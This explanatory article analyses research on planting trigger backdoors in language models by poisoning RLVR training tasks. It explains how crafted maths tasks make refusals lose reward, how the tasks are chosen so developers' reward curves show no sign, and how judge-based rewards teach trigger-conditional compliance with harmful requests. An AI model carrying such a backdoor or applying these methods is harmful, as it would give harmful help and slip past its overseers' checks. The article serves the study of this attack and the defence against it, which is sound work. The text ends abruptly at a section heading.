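# Trigger backdoors planted through poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

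## How reinforcement learning with checked answers works, and where a backdoor could enter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each task several times, the program scores every attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, after a model has learned to write from large amounts of text. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. It adapts the established method of training on human feedback by replacing the learned model of human preferences with a verification function.

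A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with example answers that the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need example answers, but an attacker can still slip crafted tasks into the training set. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether that, or some stronger form of access, is enough to plant a backdoor. The result depends largely on how training turns an answer's score into a change in the model.

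### From one maths task to an update

Suppose a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 of them, and a training task asks how many are left. The training set holds a prompt with that question and a stored answer, 25, but needs no worked solution. During training, the model writes, say, eight complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In this example, one rollout arrives at 25 and the other seven get it wrong. The checker, which much of the literature calls a verifier, extracts the final number from each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it matches 25 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the submitted code against tests, as Moya, Thornley and Lin explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026).

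Eight rewards do not yet determine how the model should change. A common way to get from one to the other is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the model's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group. A rollout's advantage is its distance from that average in standard deviations:

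*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. In the pencil example, the mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the correct rollout with a weight of 2.65, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other seven with a weight of 0.38. If four of the eight had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A correct rollout therefore gets more weight when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. The scale of the rewards makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance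 and Tsinghua University, for example, uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator in the formula are also 0. The denominator is 0 too, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it. The task then contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a later paper on adaptive sampling, points out that with a fixed group size, this filter mostly discards the hardest tasks, because a model with a low chance of success will usually fail every attempt.

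In *DeepSeekMath*'s standard version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, although the checker compares only the final number. If the one correct rollout had opened with a remark about the weather, the remark would have received the same +2.65 as the arithmetic. Across many tasks, such remarks appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so their effects on training roughly cancel unless something in the task makes the remark and the reward occur together. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen identify this use of a single advantage per rollout as the root cause of GRPO's vulnerability to poisoned answers.

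Moya and colleagues point out that RLVR maximises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is good. They also prove that the full training record of prompts, rollouts and scores has the same statistical distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. The proof assumes that the record contains no judgement of correctness other than the checker's. A person who reads the rollouts would add such a judgement, but someone who watches only the reward curve would not.

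### Reward can strengthen only what the model already produces

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the trigger as a transformation *T* that turns a prompt *x* into *T*(*x*). A model with a backdoor responds normally to *x* and gives the attacker's output on *T*(*x*). A model that answers harmful requests with or without the trigger has lost its safety training rather than gained a backdoor, and any ordinary test would reveal this. The transformation can add a phrase or a date, or change the style of the whole prompt. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a style trigger that rewrites a request as a maths problem.

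In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate given answers, an attacker can plant such behaviour directly. The attacker adds the trigger to a harmful request and replaces the refusal in the training data with a harmful response. Training then raises the probability of each token in that response, even if the model would have been very unlikely to write it. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of 4,500 refusal examples (about 90). The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, counting one response per request, and with almost none that didn't.

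An RLVR attacker has no response to replace. The training set contains the prompt and the stored answer, and the model writes everything else. If no rollout shows the wanted behaviour, there is nothing for the reward to strengthen. Let *p* be the probability that a single rollout shows it. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one such rollout is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which comes to about 8% when *p* is 0.01 and 34% when *p* is 0.05. Larger groups help the attacker, as they help anyone who wants the model to find something rare. *DAPO* samples 16 rollouts per task and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64, which gives the following chances:

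| Probability in one rollout | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

These figures slightly overstate the attacker's chances, because a rollout that shows the behaviour must also satisfy the checker, and rollouts without the behaviour must score lower. A model that complies with a harmful request and then gets the pencil problem wrong earns no reward. If a refusal followed by "25" also passes, refusing and complying earn the same reward, and the update favours neither. A poisoned task must therefore make the reward depend on the behaviour, even though the checker measures something else.

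An average rate of harmful responses across many requests does not determine how many groups of rollouts would carry a signal. Khursheed and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave seriously harmful responses to 8% of the requests they had rewritten as maths, with one response per request, before they did any training. If every request had the same 8% chance, about 49% of groups of eight would contain a harmful rollout. If the model instead always answered 8% of the requests harmfully and never answered the rest, every group would be uniform and, under a pass-or-fail score, none would carry a signal. The truth is presumably between these extremes.

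Repeating a task makes it more likely that at least one rollout will show the behaviour. At eight rollouts per pass, five passes over the training set give each task 40 rollouts, and at *p* = 0.01 the chance of at least one hit rises to 33% even if *p* stays fixed. Once a hit occurs, its large advantage raises *p*, so the next group is more likely to contain the behaviour. This repeats until the attacker has succeeded and nearly every rollout shows the behaviour, at which point the signal disappears again.

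This climb can be slow at first. GRPO inherited clipping from PPO, and clipping limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. *DAPO* points out that under the usual factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in a round, while the limit doesn't restrict increases for a token at 90%. *DAPO* raises the factor to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can grow faster. The aim was more varied reasoning, though the same change would presumably help a rare planted behaviour. *DAPO* also removes the penalty that earlier systems used to hold a model near its starting point.

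This limits the kinds of backdoor an attacker can plant. An attacker can't train the model to output a long random string that the prompt does not contain, because no realistic number of rollouts would include it. Compliance with harmful requests is a better target, since safety training makes it rare without removing it. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained models under several jailbreaking methods (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) and found more harmful outputs as they drew more samples. An attacker who writes the prompt can also try to word it in a way that raises *p*.

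### What the attacker controls

The published experiments give the attacker very different kinds of access, and an attack that succeeds with one kind may not work with another. With the least access, the attacker only contributes prompts and their stored answers, and the developer's own checker scores the rollouts as usual. Guo and colleagues assume this level of access, in which the attacker publishes a dataset and a developer mixes it into a larger one and trains normally. The assumption is fairly realistic. The *DAPO* team assembled its 17,000 maths tasks from the web and competition sites by scraping and manual annotation, then had a language model rewrite questions so that each answer became an integer. Matching an integer is a reliable way to grade mathematics, but it doesn't check what else a prompt may ask for.

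A more powerful attacker also controls the scoring. A programming task, for instance, may come with its own tests, and whoever wrote them decides which programs earn a reward. For open-ended work, which a program cannot check, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model acting as judge applies to each rollout. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of faulty rewards in RLVR, describes strong dependence on the judge's quality as a drawback of rubrics. Khursheed and colleagues built a malicious version of this setup. Each harmful request appears twice, once plainly and once with the trigger, and the judge rewards compliance with the triggered copy and penalizes compliance with the plain one. A judge model is not a checker in the strict sense of RLVR, but its rewards update the trained model in the same way. The attacker can therefore reward the behaviour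 directly instead of tying it to a correct number. The penalty also teaches the model to hold back when the trigger is missing. An attacker who controls only the tasks and stored answers must rely on the rest of the training set, or on the model's existing habits, for that restraint.

Some attackers run the whole training themselves and release the model for others to download. They control the data, the rewards and the method, and may not need reinforcement learning at all. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor is an extra call to an outside tool, and the attacker installs it by SFT on conversations with that call inserted. In an optional GRPO phase that follows, one part of the reward encourages the model to make the malicious call exactly once on poisoned examples, and another cancels the reward for making it on benign ones. SFT alone already made the trigger reliable. GRPO had a measurable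 effect only when the model sampled with some randomness, and did not improve the trigger's reliability when the model always chose its most likely next token. Results from attackers with full control are therefore weak evidence about poisoned tasks, unless the experimenters separate the effects of SFT from those of the reward.

An attacker with access to the rollouts controls less than one who runs the training, but can write rollout text directly, which a task author cannot. In decentralised training, separate machines generate rollouts and exchange them as text, and each machine scores the pooled rollouts and updates its own copy of the model. Blagoev and colleagues study dishonest participants who write and submit rollouts with correct final answers and unwanted content elsewhere. The honest machines reward these rollouts for their correct answers, and their models learn the unwanted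 content too. Because the attacker writes the text, the model doesn't have to sample the unwanted content itself before training can reinforce it. The attack therefore resembles poisoning SFT data, except that the rollouts must pass a checker.

### The earlier route through human feedback

Before RLVR became common, attackers could target the people whose judgements shaped the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to maximize the reward model's scores. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack by one of the annotators, who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer in each pair as better.

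Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt a reward model of 7 billion parameters. It preferred the safe answer in 42.5% of triggered test cases, down from 73.3%, while its accuracy without the trigger did not change. Transferring the backdoor to the language model was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, for models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr had expected some difficulty because, during the reinforcement learning phase, the attacker can choose the prompts but can neither choose nor label what the model generates.

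Sanderson and colleagues later found an even greater gap between corrupting the reward and corrupting the model. Poisoning 5% of the preference data produced almost no harmful compliance on its own. Poisoning only the earlier SFT stage also failed, because clean PPO afterwards drove the behaviour close to zero. Poisoning both stages worked in most of the models they tried, but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The sampling requirement may explain why both were needed. SFT would get the model to produce the behaviour after the trigger, and the corrupted reward would then preserve it, although their experiment does not isolate the cause. This may also help explain why 5% was enough for Rando and Tramèr, whose models had seen the poisoned conversations during SFT, though they report that the attack works without that step.

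### The claim that GRPO is robust by construction

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", as they explained in an appendix in June 2026. They argue that the model generates its own answers and a rule scores them, so there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. They also exclude the attack by Blagoev and colleagues, which relies on untrusted machines, because they assume that training runs centrally on trusted ones.

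As a statement about preference labels in RLVR this is right. Rando and Tramèr's malicious annotator has nothing to do in a system where a program compares two numbers. The protection comes from the checker, however, and not from GRPO. *DeepSeekMath*'s original version of the algorithm scored rollouts with a learned reward model, and nothing in the advantage formula depends on where the rewards come from. A developer who ran GRPO on scores from a model of human preferences would be open to the old attack again. (*DeepSeekMath*'s own reward model learned from rule-based judgements of correctness, so that particular system did not depend on annotators' preferences.)

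The larger omission in Sanderson and colleagues' argument is the tasks. RLVR does without preference labels, but it still takes in outside data as prompts, stored answers and test suites. Their conclusion that there is "no injection surface" for someone who wants to corrupt alignment training is therefore too broad. They define data poisoning as injecting malicious examples into a training set, and a crafted maths task fits that definition even if it leaves the checker alone and carries a correct stored answer. The task changes the situation in which the model earns the reward, so that the rollouts that pass also contain the backdoor behaviour. The main obstacle is that the model must first produce the behaviour by itself, and Guo and colleagues report overcoming this with 200 poisoned tasks.

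## Two hundred poisoned tasks with an untouched checker

The Asymmetric Chain Backdoor, an attack described by Guo and colleagues, mixes 200 poisoned tasks with correct stored answers into roughly ten thousand ordinary ones. Training on this mixture led five safety-trained models to answer most harmful test requests that contained the trigger. The mechanism is easy to follow on a single task, but the size of the effect is harder to determine.

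### How a refusal comes to cost a maths mark

A poisoned version of the pencil problem, whose stored answer is 25, asks for both the number of pencils left and an answer to a harmful request. The trigger comes before both requests and is a long set of instructions with worked examples, including a rule that a refusal ends the answer. If the model follows this rule and refuses, it stops before giving the number, so the checker returns 0. If it answers both parts and gets the arithmetic right, it earns 1, because the checker compares only the number with the stored answer and does not evaluate the harmful text.

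The rule leaves the choice between answering and refusing to chance, and the worked examples show both outcomes, but only an answer can earn the reward. Guo and colleagues report that telling a model outright to comply often backfires because it strengthens the model's defences. The neutral wording gets at least some harmful answers into the rollouts, which training can then reinforce.

Suppose five of eight rollouts refuse and stop. The other three answer both parts, but one of them gets the arithmetic wrong. The two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73, which applies equally to the harmful text and the sum. The other six have −0.58 each, including the one that complied but got the sum wrong. The update still favors compliance overall, because the three compliant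 rollouts have a combined advantage of +2.89 and the five refusals have −2.89.

The checker returns only 1 or 0. Guo and colleagues describe positive rewards for harmful responses and negative rewards for refusals in their abstract, which is true of the advantages computed from those scores. A refusal gets a negative advantage only when other rollouts in its group score higher.

### Solving the problem and declining the rest

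The checker does not enforce the rule, so a model could work out that 25 pencils are left, decline the harmful request, and still get the same reward as one that complied with everything.

A simplified picture of training shows how this loophole could weaken the attack. The reward discourages refusals that cut the answer short, but not those that come after the maths. If training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, two kinds with equal rewards keep the same ratio. Suppose a model initially complies in full three times as often as it solves the problem but declines the rest of the request. Once outright refusals have disappeared, it will comply in full 75% of the time and solve the problem but decline the rest 25% of the time.

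The design makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the model will solve the problem and decline the rest. The worked examples place the decision to refuse before any maths, so a model that imitates them has already committed itself by the time it starts calculating. Guo and colleagues also argue that safety training is shallow and that the unrelated text the rule makes the model write first bypasses it. They use the same argument to explain why the defences they tried lowered the ASR by only about 10% on average. They do not report in how many rollouts the model solved the problem and declined the rest, which would have settled the matter, but their test of how they selected the tasks offers some indirect evidence.

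### Selecting the tasks on other models

An attacker who publishes a dataset doesn't know which model a developer will train on it. Guo and colleagues therefore tested candidate tasks on several models from Meta's Llama 3 family and kept the 200 most promising. The harmful requests came from a pool of 1,000 they had collected from earlier work and filtered to avoid overlap with their test sets.

When selecting tasks, the attackers counted a trial answer as a success only if the number was correct and a judge model found the answer harmful. They used the judge only to prepare the data, not to train the target model. This criterion favoured tasks on which earning the reward and giving a harmful answer tended to go together, a link the ordinary checker cannot test.

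The other part favoured tasks whose trial answers had the most varied results. Variation matters even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a share *q* of a group's *G* rollouts succeeds, the absolute values of all its advantages add up to

2*G*√(*q*(1 − *q*))

For eight rollouts, this total is 8 when four succeed, about 5.3 when one succeeds, and 0 when all or none do. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success a large weight, but an evenly split group still changes the model more overall.

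The ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, used Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With both the selection for variance and the double check, the triggered attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, was 64.5% with eight attempts allowed per request. It fell to 47.8% without the selection for variance and to 32.8% without the double check.

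The last figure overstates the effect of the poisoned tasks, because the untrained model already reached 31.0% when it received the trigger. Across the three test collections that Guo and colleagues used, the version without the double check averaged 22.6%, against 23.5% for the untrained model with the trigger. Training on 200 poisoned tasks that had not passed the double check therefore added nothing to the average effect of the prompt alone. Many correct answers to those tasks may have come without harmful text, as the loophole allows, or the model may have almost always refused the tasks. The ablation cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, the attack depends on which 200 tasks the attacker places.

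### Results on five models

The five targets were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Guo and colleagues trained each model separately on about 8,000 maths tasks, 13,000 science tasks and 10,000 programming tasks, adding 200 poisoned tasks to each set. The poison rate was therefore about 2.4% for maths, 1.5% for science and 2.0% for programming, so the abstract's "less than 2%" does not quite hold for maths. All runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per task and five passes over the data, so each run presented poisoned tasks 1,000 times and produced 8,000 rollouts on them.

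The table below shows the results for maths, in percentages. ASR counts a request as a success if any of eight attempts gives a harmful answer. Clean safety combines how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, both without the trigger. The last two columns give the figure for training without poisoned tasks first, then the figure for training with them.

| Model | ASR before training | ASR after clean training | ASR after poisoned training | Clean safety | Maths accuracy |
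|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 32.5 / 32.1 | 62.1 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 | 33.5 / 33.2 | 64.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 | 37.1 / 36.8 | 68.5 / 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 | 28.2 / 27.6 | 21.3 / 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 | 22.6 / 22.1 | 37.9 / 38.1 |

Science and code gave similar results, and the ASR after poisoned training was never below 60.5%. Llama 3 had the highest average ASR, possibly in part because the attackers had selected their tasks on models from the same family. The attack didn't depend on that match, though, since the smallest Qwen model's average was within two points of Llama 3's. The poisoned models also learned their subjects about as well as the clean ones, with accuracy 0.2 points higher on average across all fifteen combinations of model and subject.

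Guo and colleagues also trained every model on the 200 poisoned tasks alone. The ASR averaged 67.5%, compared with 69.0% when they mixed the same number of poisoned tasks with clean ones. In a separate test, the size of the clean dataset made little difference. Clean safety also barely changed without clean tasks, so whatever kept the models safe when the trigger was absent was already there before training. An attacker may therefore not need to penalize harmful answers to untriggered prompts.

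Harmful behaviour climbed gradually in every model, while the spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks shrank, as expected when groups that began with mixed results become uniform. A developer watching the usual curves would have noticed little, because the overall reward and the entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choice of words is) showed no visible sign of the poison. The effect on the overall reward was small mostly because there were so few poisoned tasks. If the success rate on 200 poisoned maths tasks rose from 50% to 100%, the average over all 8,200 tasks would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Plotting the reward separately for each source of data would make the change easier to see, but success rates also climb when training is going well.

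### The figure of 73%

The abstract says that activating the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, but the table of results doesn't support that number. Triggered ASR averages 69.0% over the fifteen combinations, compared with 13.9% before training, a gap of about 55 percentage points. The gap is about 54 points against models given the same training without poisoned tasks. Even the largest rise for any single model and subject is only 68 points.

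Reading 73% as a relative change doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the share of requests that drew no harmful answer in eight attempts fell from 86% to 31%, a relative loss of 64%. The ablation figures don't match either. Guo and colleagues write that removing the double check reduced the backdoor's performance by 76% and removing the selection for variance reduced it by 31%, but averaging their three test collections gives about 65% and 26%. None of these differences overturns the result. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer still rose by 55 points, which is a large increase and the figure to use.

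### Eight attempts per request

Guo and colleagues introduce ASR as an average rate of success, but under the evaluation settings in their appendix, one harmful answer in eight attempts is enough to count as a success. This matters because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate of success in any of several attempts and the single-attempt rate are estimates of different quantities. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

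Trying each request many times at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes outputs more random) can greatly raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 plain requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model. They sent each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests produced at least one successful answer. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each on the same model had reported 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many requests in one collection of such requests were hardly harmful, which inflates both numbers.

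Counting a request as successful if any of eight attempts succeeds inflates the rate less than allowing 50 attempts does, but the single-attempt rate is still uncertain. An ASR of 69% could mean a single-attempt rate anywhere from 13.6%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed, to 69%, if some always succeed and the others never do. Before training, the range was 1.9% to 13.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues report that a mean harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35. If this score is the share of attempts that a judge found harmful, the poisoned model complied in about a third of attempts.

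An attacker who can ask again may be content with that, but it makes the 69% a poor basis for comparing this attack with the SFT backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, which exceeded 90% with one response per request.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag about 15% of requests at least once in eight attempts, which is roughly the ASR that the models had before training. False alarms could therefore account for most of the low starting rates, but they could account for most of the high rates after poisoning only if the judge made far more mistakes on the poisoned models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that error rates can vary with the method of attack. The answers here are unusual because a harmful passage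 may follow a correct solution to a maths problem, so one of the judges is instructed to find the part that responds to the harmful request and evaluate it on its own.

### A trigger that works before any poisoning

The trigger in this attack is an elaborate prompt that can weaken refusals by itself, whereas many backdoors use an odd word or phrase that has no particular effect on a clean model. On HarmBench, before the poisoned training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer within eight attempts to 23.0% of plain requests and 31.0% of requests with the trigger. Poisoned training raised the rate with the trigger to 64.5%. The prompt alone therefore accounts for 8 points of the 41.5-point increase from 23.0% to 64.5%.

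How large that part is depends on the judge. Guo and colleagues used three automatic judges, each on three collections of requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, with 400, 100 and 313 requests respectively. Two of the judges decide whether an answer is harmful, while StrongREJECT's judge grades how harmful it is. Averaging their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the three collections gives the following:

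| Judge | Untrained, no trigger | Untrained, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench judge | 14.0% | 23.5% | 65.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 19.6% | 21.8% | 55.7% |
| StrongREJECT score | 14.4 | 10.4 | 37.5 |

All three judges registered a large increase from poisoning, which is good evidence that the increase is real. A single judge can be badly misleading, as an example from Nguyen and colleagues shows. Attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. In many of one model's supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

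The trigger's measured effect on the untrained model varies by judge. The trigger added almost ten points under the JailbreakBench judge but made the answers slightly less harmful by the StrongREJECT score. Guo and colleagues state that the model showed no dependence on the trigger before the attack, which fits the HarmBench classifier's results reasonably well but not the JailbreakBench judge's.

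The main table's attack success rates before training seem to come from the JailbreakBench judge and requests without the trigger, since its 13.9% for this model almost matches the 14.0% here. Using triggered requests both before and after training lowers the estimated effect of poisoning from about 51 percentage points to about 42. The ideal comparison would test the trigger on a model that had the same training on clean tasks. The table's 15.6% for the cleanly trained model is probably not that figure, because it is much closer to the untriggered result than to the triggered one.

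Some head start of this kind may be hard to avoid in reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues measured one too. Before training, their model complied with 8% of requests that contained the trigger and none of the plain requests. The result is a backdoor because of how much training amplifies the trigger's effect, provided that the model's behaviour without the trigger stays the same.

### Behaviour without the trigger

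The evidence for this last condition is the clean safety score, which averaged 30.8% after poisoned training and 31.0% after clean training. The difference is tiny, but the score is poorly suited to detecting a leak because, as Guo and colleagues describe it, it covers two tests. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests that a model should refuse, and XSTest checks whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that became more willing to answer everything would do worse on the first and better on the second, so the combined score might barely change.

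Clean safety is also a mean over eight attempts, whereas an attack counts toward ASR if it succeeds once. Suppose poisoning raised the chance of a harmful answer to an untriggered request from 1% to 3% per attempt. The mean would change by two percentage points, while the chance of at least one harmful answer in eight independent attempts would rise from 7.7% to 21.6%.

The scores are also puzzlingly low. Before any training, the five models scored only 28% to 38%, although the same models gave no harmful answer in eight attempts to most of the plain requests in the ASR tests. Guo and colleagues do not explain this. The most useful missing number is the poisoned model's ASR on the same requests without the trigger, measured with the same judges and eight attempts per request.

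### Other jailbreaks and other kinds of harm

An attacker could also get harmful answers with an ordinary jailbreak, without poisoning the training data. Guo and colleagues tested three jailbreaks on the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to revise a prompt repeatedly until the target complies, reached 56% and 60% by the JailbreakBench judge, averaged over the three collections. PAP, which wraps a request in human persuasion techniques, reached 74%. The backdoor's 65% is higher than the rates for PAIR and TAP but lower than PAP's. Its practical advantage is that the attacker can put the same trigger in front of any request, without a second model to rewrite it.

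The trigger also combines well with these methods. With it, PAIR and TAP reached about 83% on the poisoned model, and PAP reached 86%. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the trigger, because the comparison lacks results for the three jailbreaks alone on the poisoned model. If they also worked better without the trigger, the training would have weakened the model's safety more generally.

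The backdoor worked on requests well beyond the kind in the poisoned tasks. Guo and colleagues tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for tool-using models, and RedCode-G, a set of requests for harmful software. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average ASR rose from 21.7% to 81.9%, more than twice what a backdoor planted by SFT achieved. This fits the idea that the model had learned from the reward a general habit of complying after the trigger, since the training included no fixed response to memorise.

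### A model that reasons at length

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice what the trigger is doing. To test this, Guo and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger model. The ASR rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after poisoned training on maths and to 79.6% after poisoned training on code, so reasoning evidently did not protect this model. But the model has only 1.5 billion parameters and started with a higher ASR than four of the other five models, so this result is weak evidence of what a large reasoning model would do.

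The ASR rose slightly with the length of the reasoning, from 83.0% for chains below 500 tokens to 85.5% for those between 500 and 1,500 and 87.0% for longer ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but they sorted answers by length and did not make the model reason for longer. A detailed harmful answer may take more words than a refusal. The four-point difference is also small, and sampling error alone could produce it if the test used all 813 requests from the three collections, because the shortest and longest groups would then contain fewer than 200 requests each. It is unclear how they assigned a request to a group when its eight attempts differed in length.

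### Stated limits and the lack of a replication

Guo and colleagues say the length of their trigger is a weakness. A backdoor planted by SFT can use a single word, while theirs needs long instructions to manipulate the reward, which are easier to detect even when disguised. The poisoned tasks are also easier to detect because each contains a harmful request that is out of place in a maths problem. A developer who screened the prompts for harmful content would have a good chance of finding them. Guo and colleagues add that the method is impractical for tasks such as classification or sentiment analysis, and that so far it can plant only a general jailbreak.

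No independent replication seems to have appeared. The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues comes closest, but it rewards harmful answers directly, so it doesn't test whether an ordinary checker can be made to reward them by accident.

The number of training runs behind each result is also unknown. ACL, the conference that accepted the work, asks authors whether they report error bars and make clear if a result comes from a single run. Guo and colleagues answered yes and cited their appendix on the experimental setup, but it doesn't give the number of runs. Small differences between models or subjects may therefore be noise. The main effect is less likely to be noise, because it appeared in all fifteen combinations of model and subject, with a rise of more than 42 points in each.

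## A judge that rewards harmful answers only when the trigger is present

The attacker behind the Asymmetric Chain Backdoor can reward harmful answers only indirectly, and cannot penalise them when the trigger is missing. Khursheed and colleagues avoid both restrictions by controlling the reward themselves. Their method, which they call conditional anti-refusal RL, uses a language model to score how fully each answer does what the user asked. Complying with a harmful request raises the reward if the request contains the trigger and lowers it otherwise.

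They used poisoning mainly to find out whether a model that has learned to follow written principles keeps to them when later training rewards the opposite. They had to plant a triggered behaviour and measure it carefully with and without the trigger, which Guo and colleagues did only in part.

### One request with two opposite rewards

The trigger is the style of a formal maths problem, so no fixed phrase reveals it. Another language model, adapted to refuse very rarely, rewrote the requests in this style.

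Each training step uses 32 requests, both in plain form and rewritten as maths, which makes 64 prompts, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each. Half of the requests are harmful. The others are ordinary chat or borderline requests, of the kind that cautious models tend to refuse. The reward has the following sign:

| Requests per step | Plain form | Rewritten as maths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 harmful | Delivering lowers the reward | Delivering raises the reward |
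| 8 borderline | Delivering raises the reward | Delivering raises the reward |
| 8 ordinary chat | Delivering raises the reward | Delivering raises the reward |

The trigger is therefore present in half of the prompts, and a quarter are both triggered and harmful. Because only one of the six combinations discourages an answer, the model can't do well by refusing every plain prompt or every prompt that looks risky.

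The judge gives up to five points for how completely an answer covers the request and up to five for how usable it is, with instructions to ignore whether the model should have answered. The reward is the total divided by ten, made negative for plain harmful requests. The judge always reads the plain request, even when the model saw the maths version, so a model scores badly if it works through the mathematical wording without supplying what the user wanted. This closes the loophole that the Asymmetric Chain Backdoor leaves for a model that solves the maths and declines the rest.

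Suppose one of the 16 rollouts complies fully and the other 15 refuse. A flat refusal scores one point out of ten on the judge's scale, so with the trigger the rewards are 1 and 0.1. Under GRPO, the compliant rollout has an advantage of +3.87 and each refusal has −0.26. If the rollouts are the same without the trigger, the rewards are −1 and −0.1, and the advantages are −3.87 and +0.26. Removing the trigger therefore reverses the sign of each answer's advantage and leaves its size unchanged.

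### Why the pair teaches a condition

A simplified model of the training shows what the penalty adds. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model complies with a harmful request in its maths form, and *p*₀ the probability that it complies with the plain form. Suppose training can adjust two things: a general willingness to comply, which raises both probabilities, and an extra willingness that applies only with the trigger and raises *p*₁ alone. If every answer either complies or refuses, and groups are large, GRPO raises the extra willingness (in log-odds) at a rate proportional to

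√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))

and changes the general willingness at a rate proportional to

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) − √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))

The first term comes from the groups where compliance is rewarded, and the second from those where it is penalized. Without the penalty, the second term disappears and both kinds of willingness grow at the same rate. The model would then become more compliant with or without the trigger, since answering plain harmful requests would carry no penalty.

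The penalty does not prevent this at the start. While the model refuses every plain request, the groups for those requests are uniform and have almost no effect. At *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₀ = 0.1, the general willingness is still rising, because 0.49 − 0.30 is positive. Later, when the model nearly always complies after the trigger, the rewarded groups become uniform and lose their effect. At *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₀ = 0.2, the general willingness falls, because 0.22 − 0.40 is negative. If this is roughly right, some harmful compliance should appear on plain requests partway through training and then decline.

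### From 8% to 82% in sixty steps

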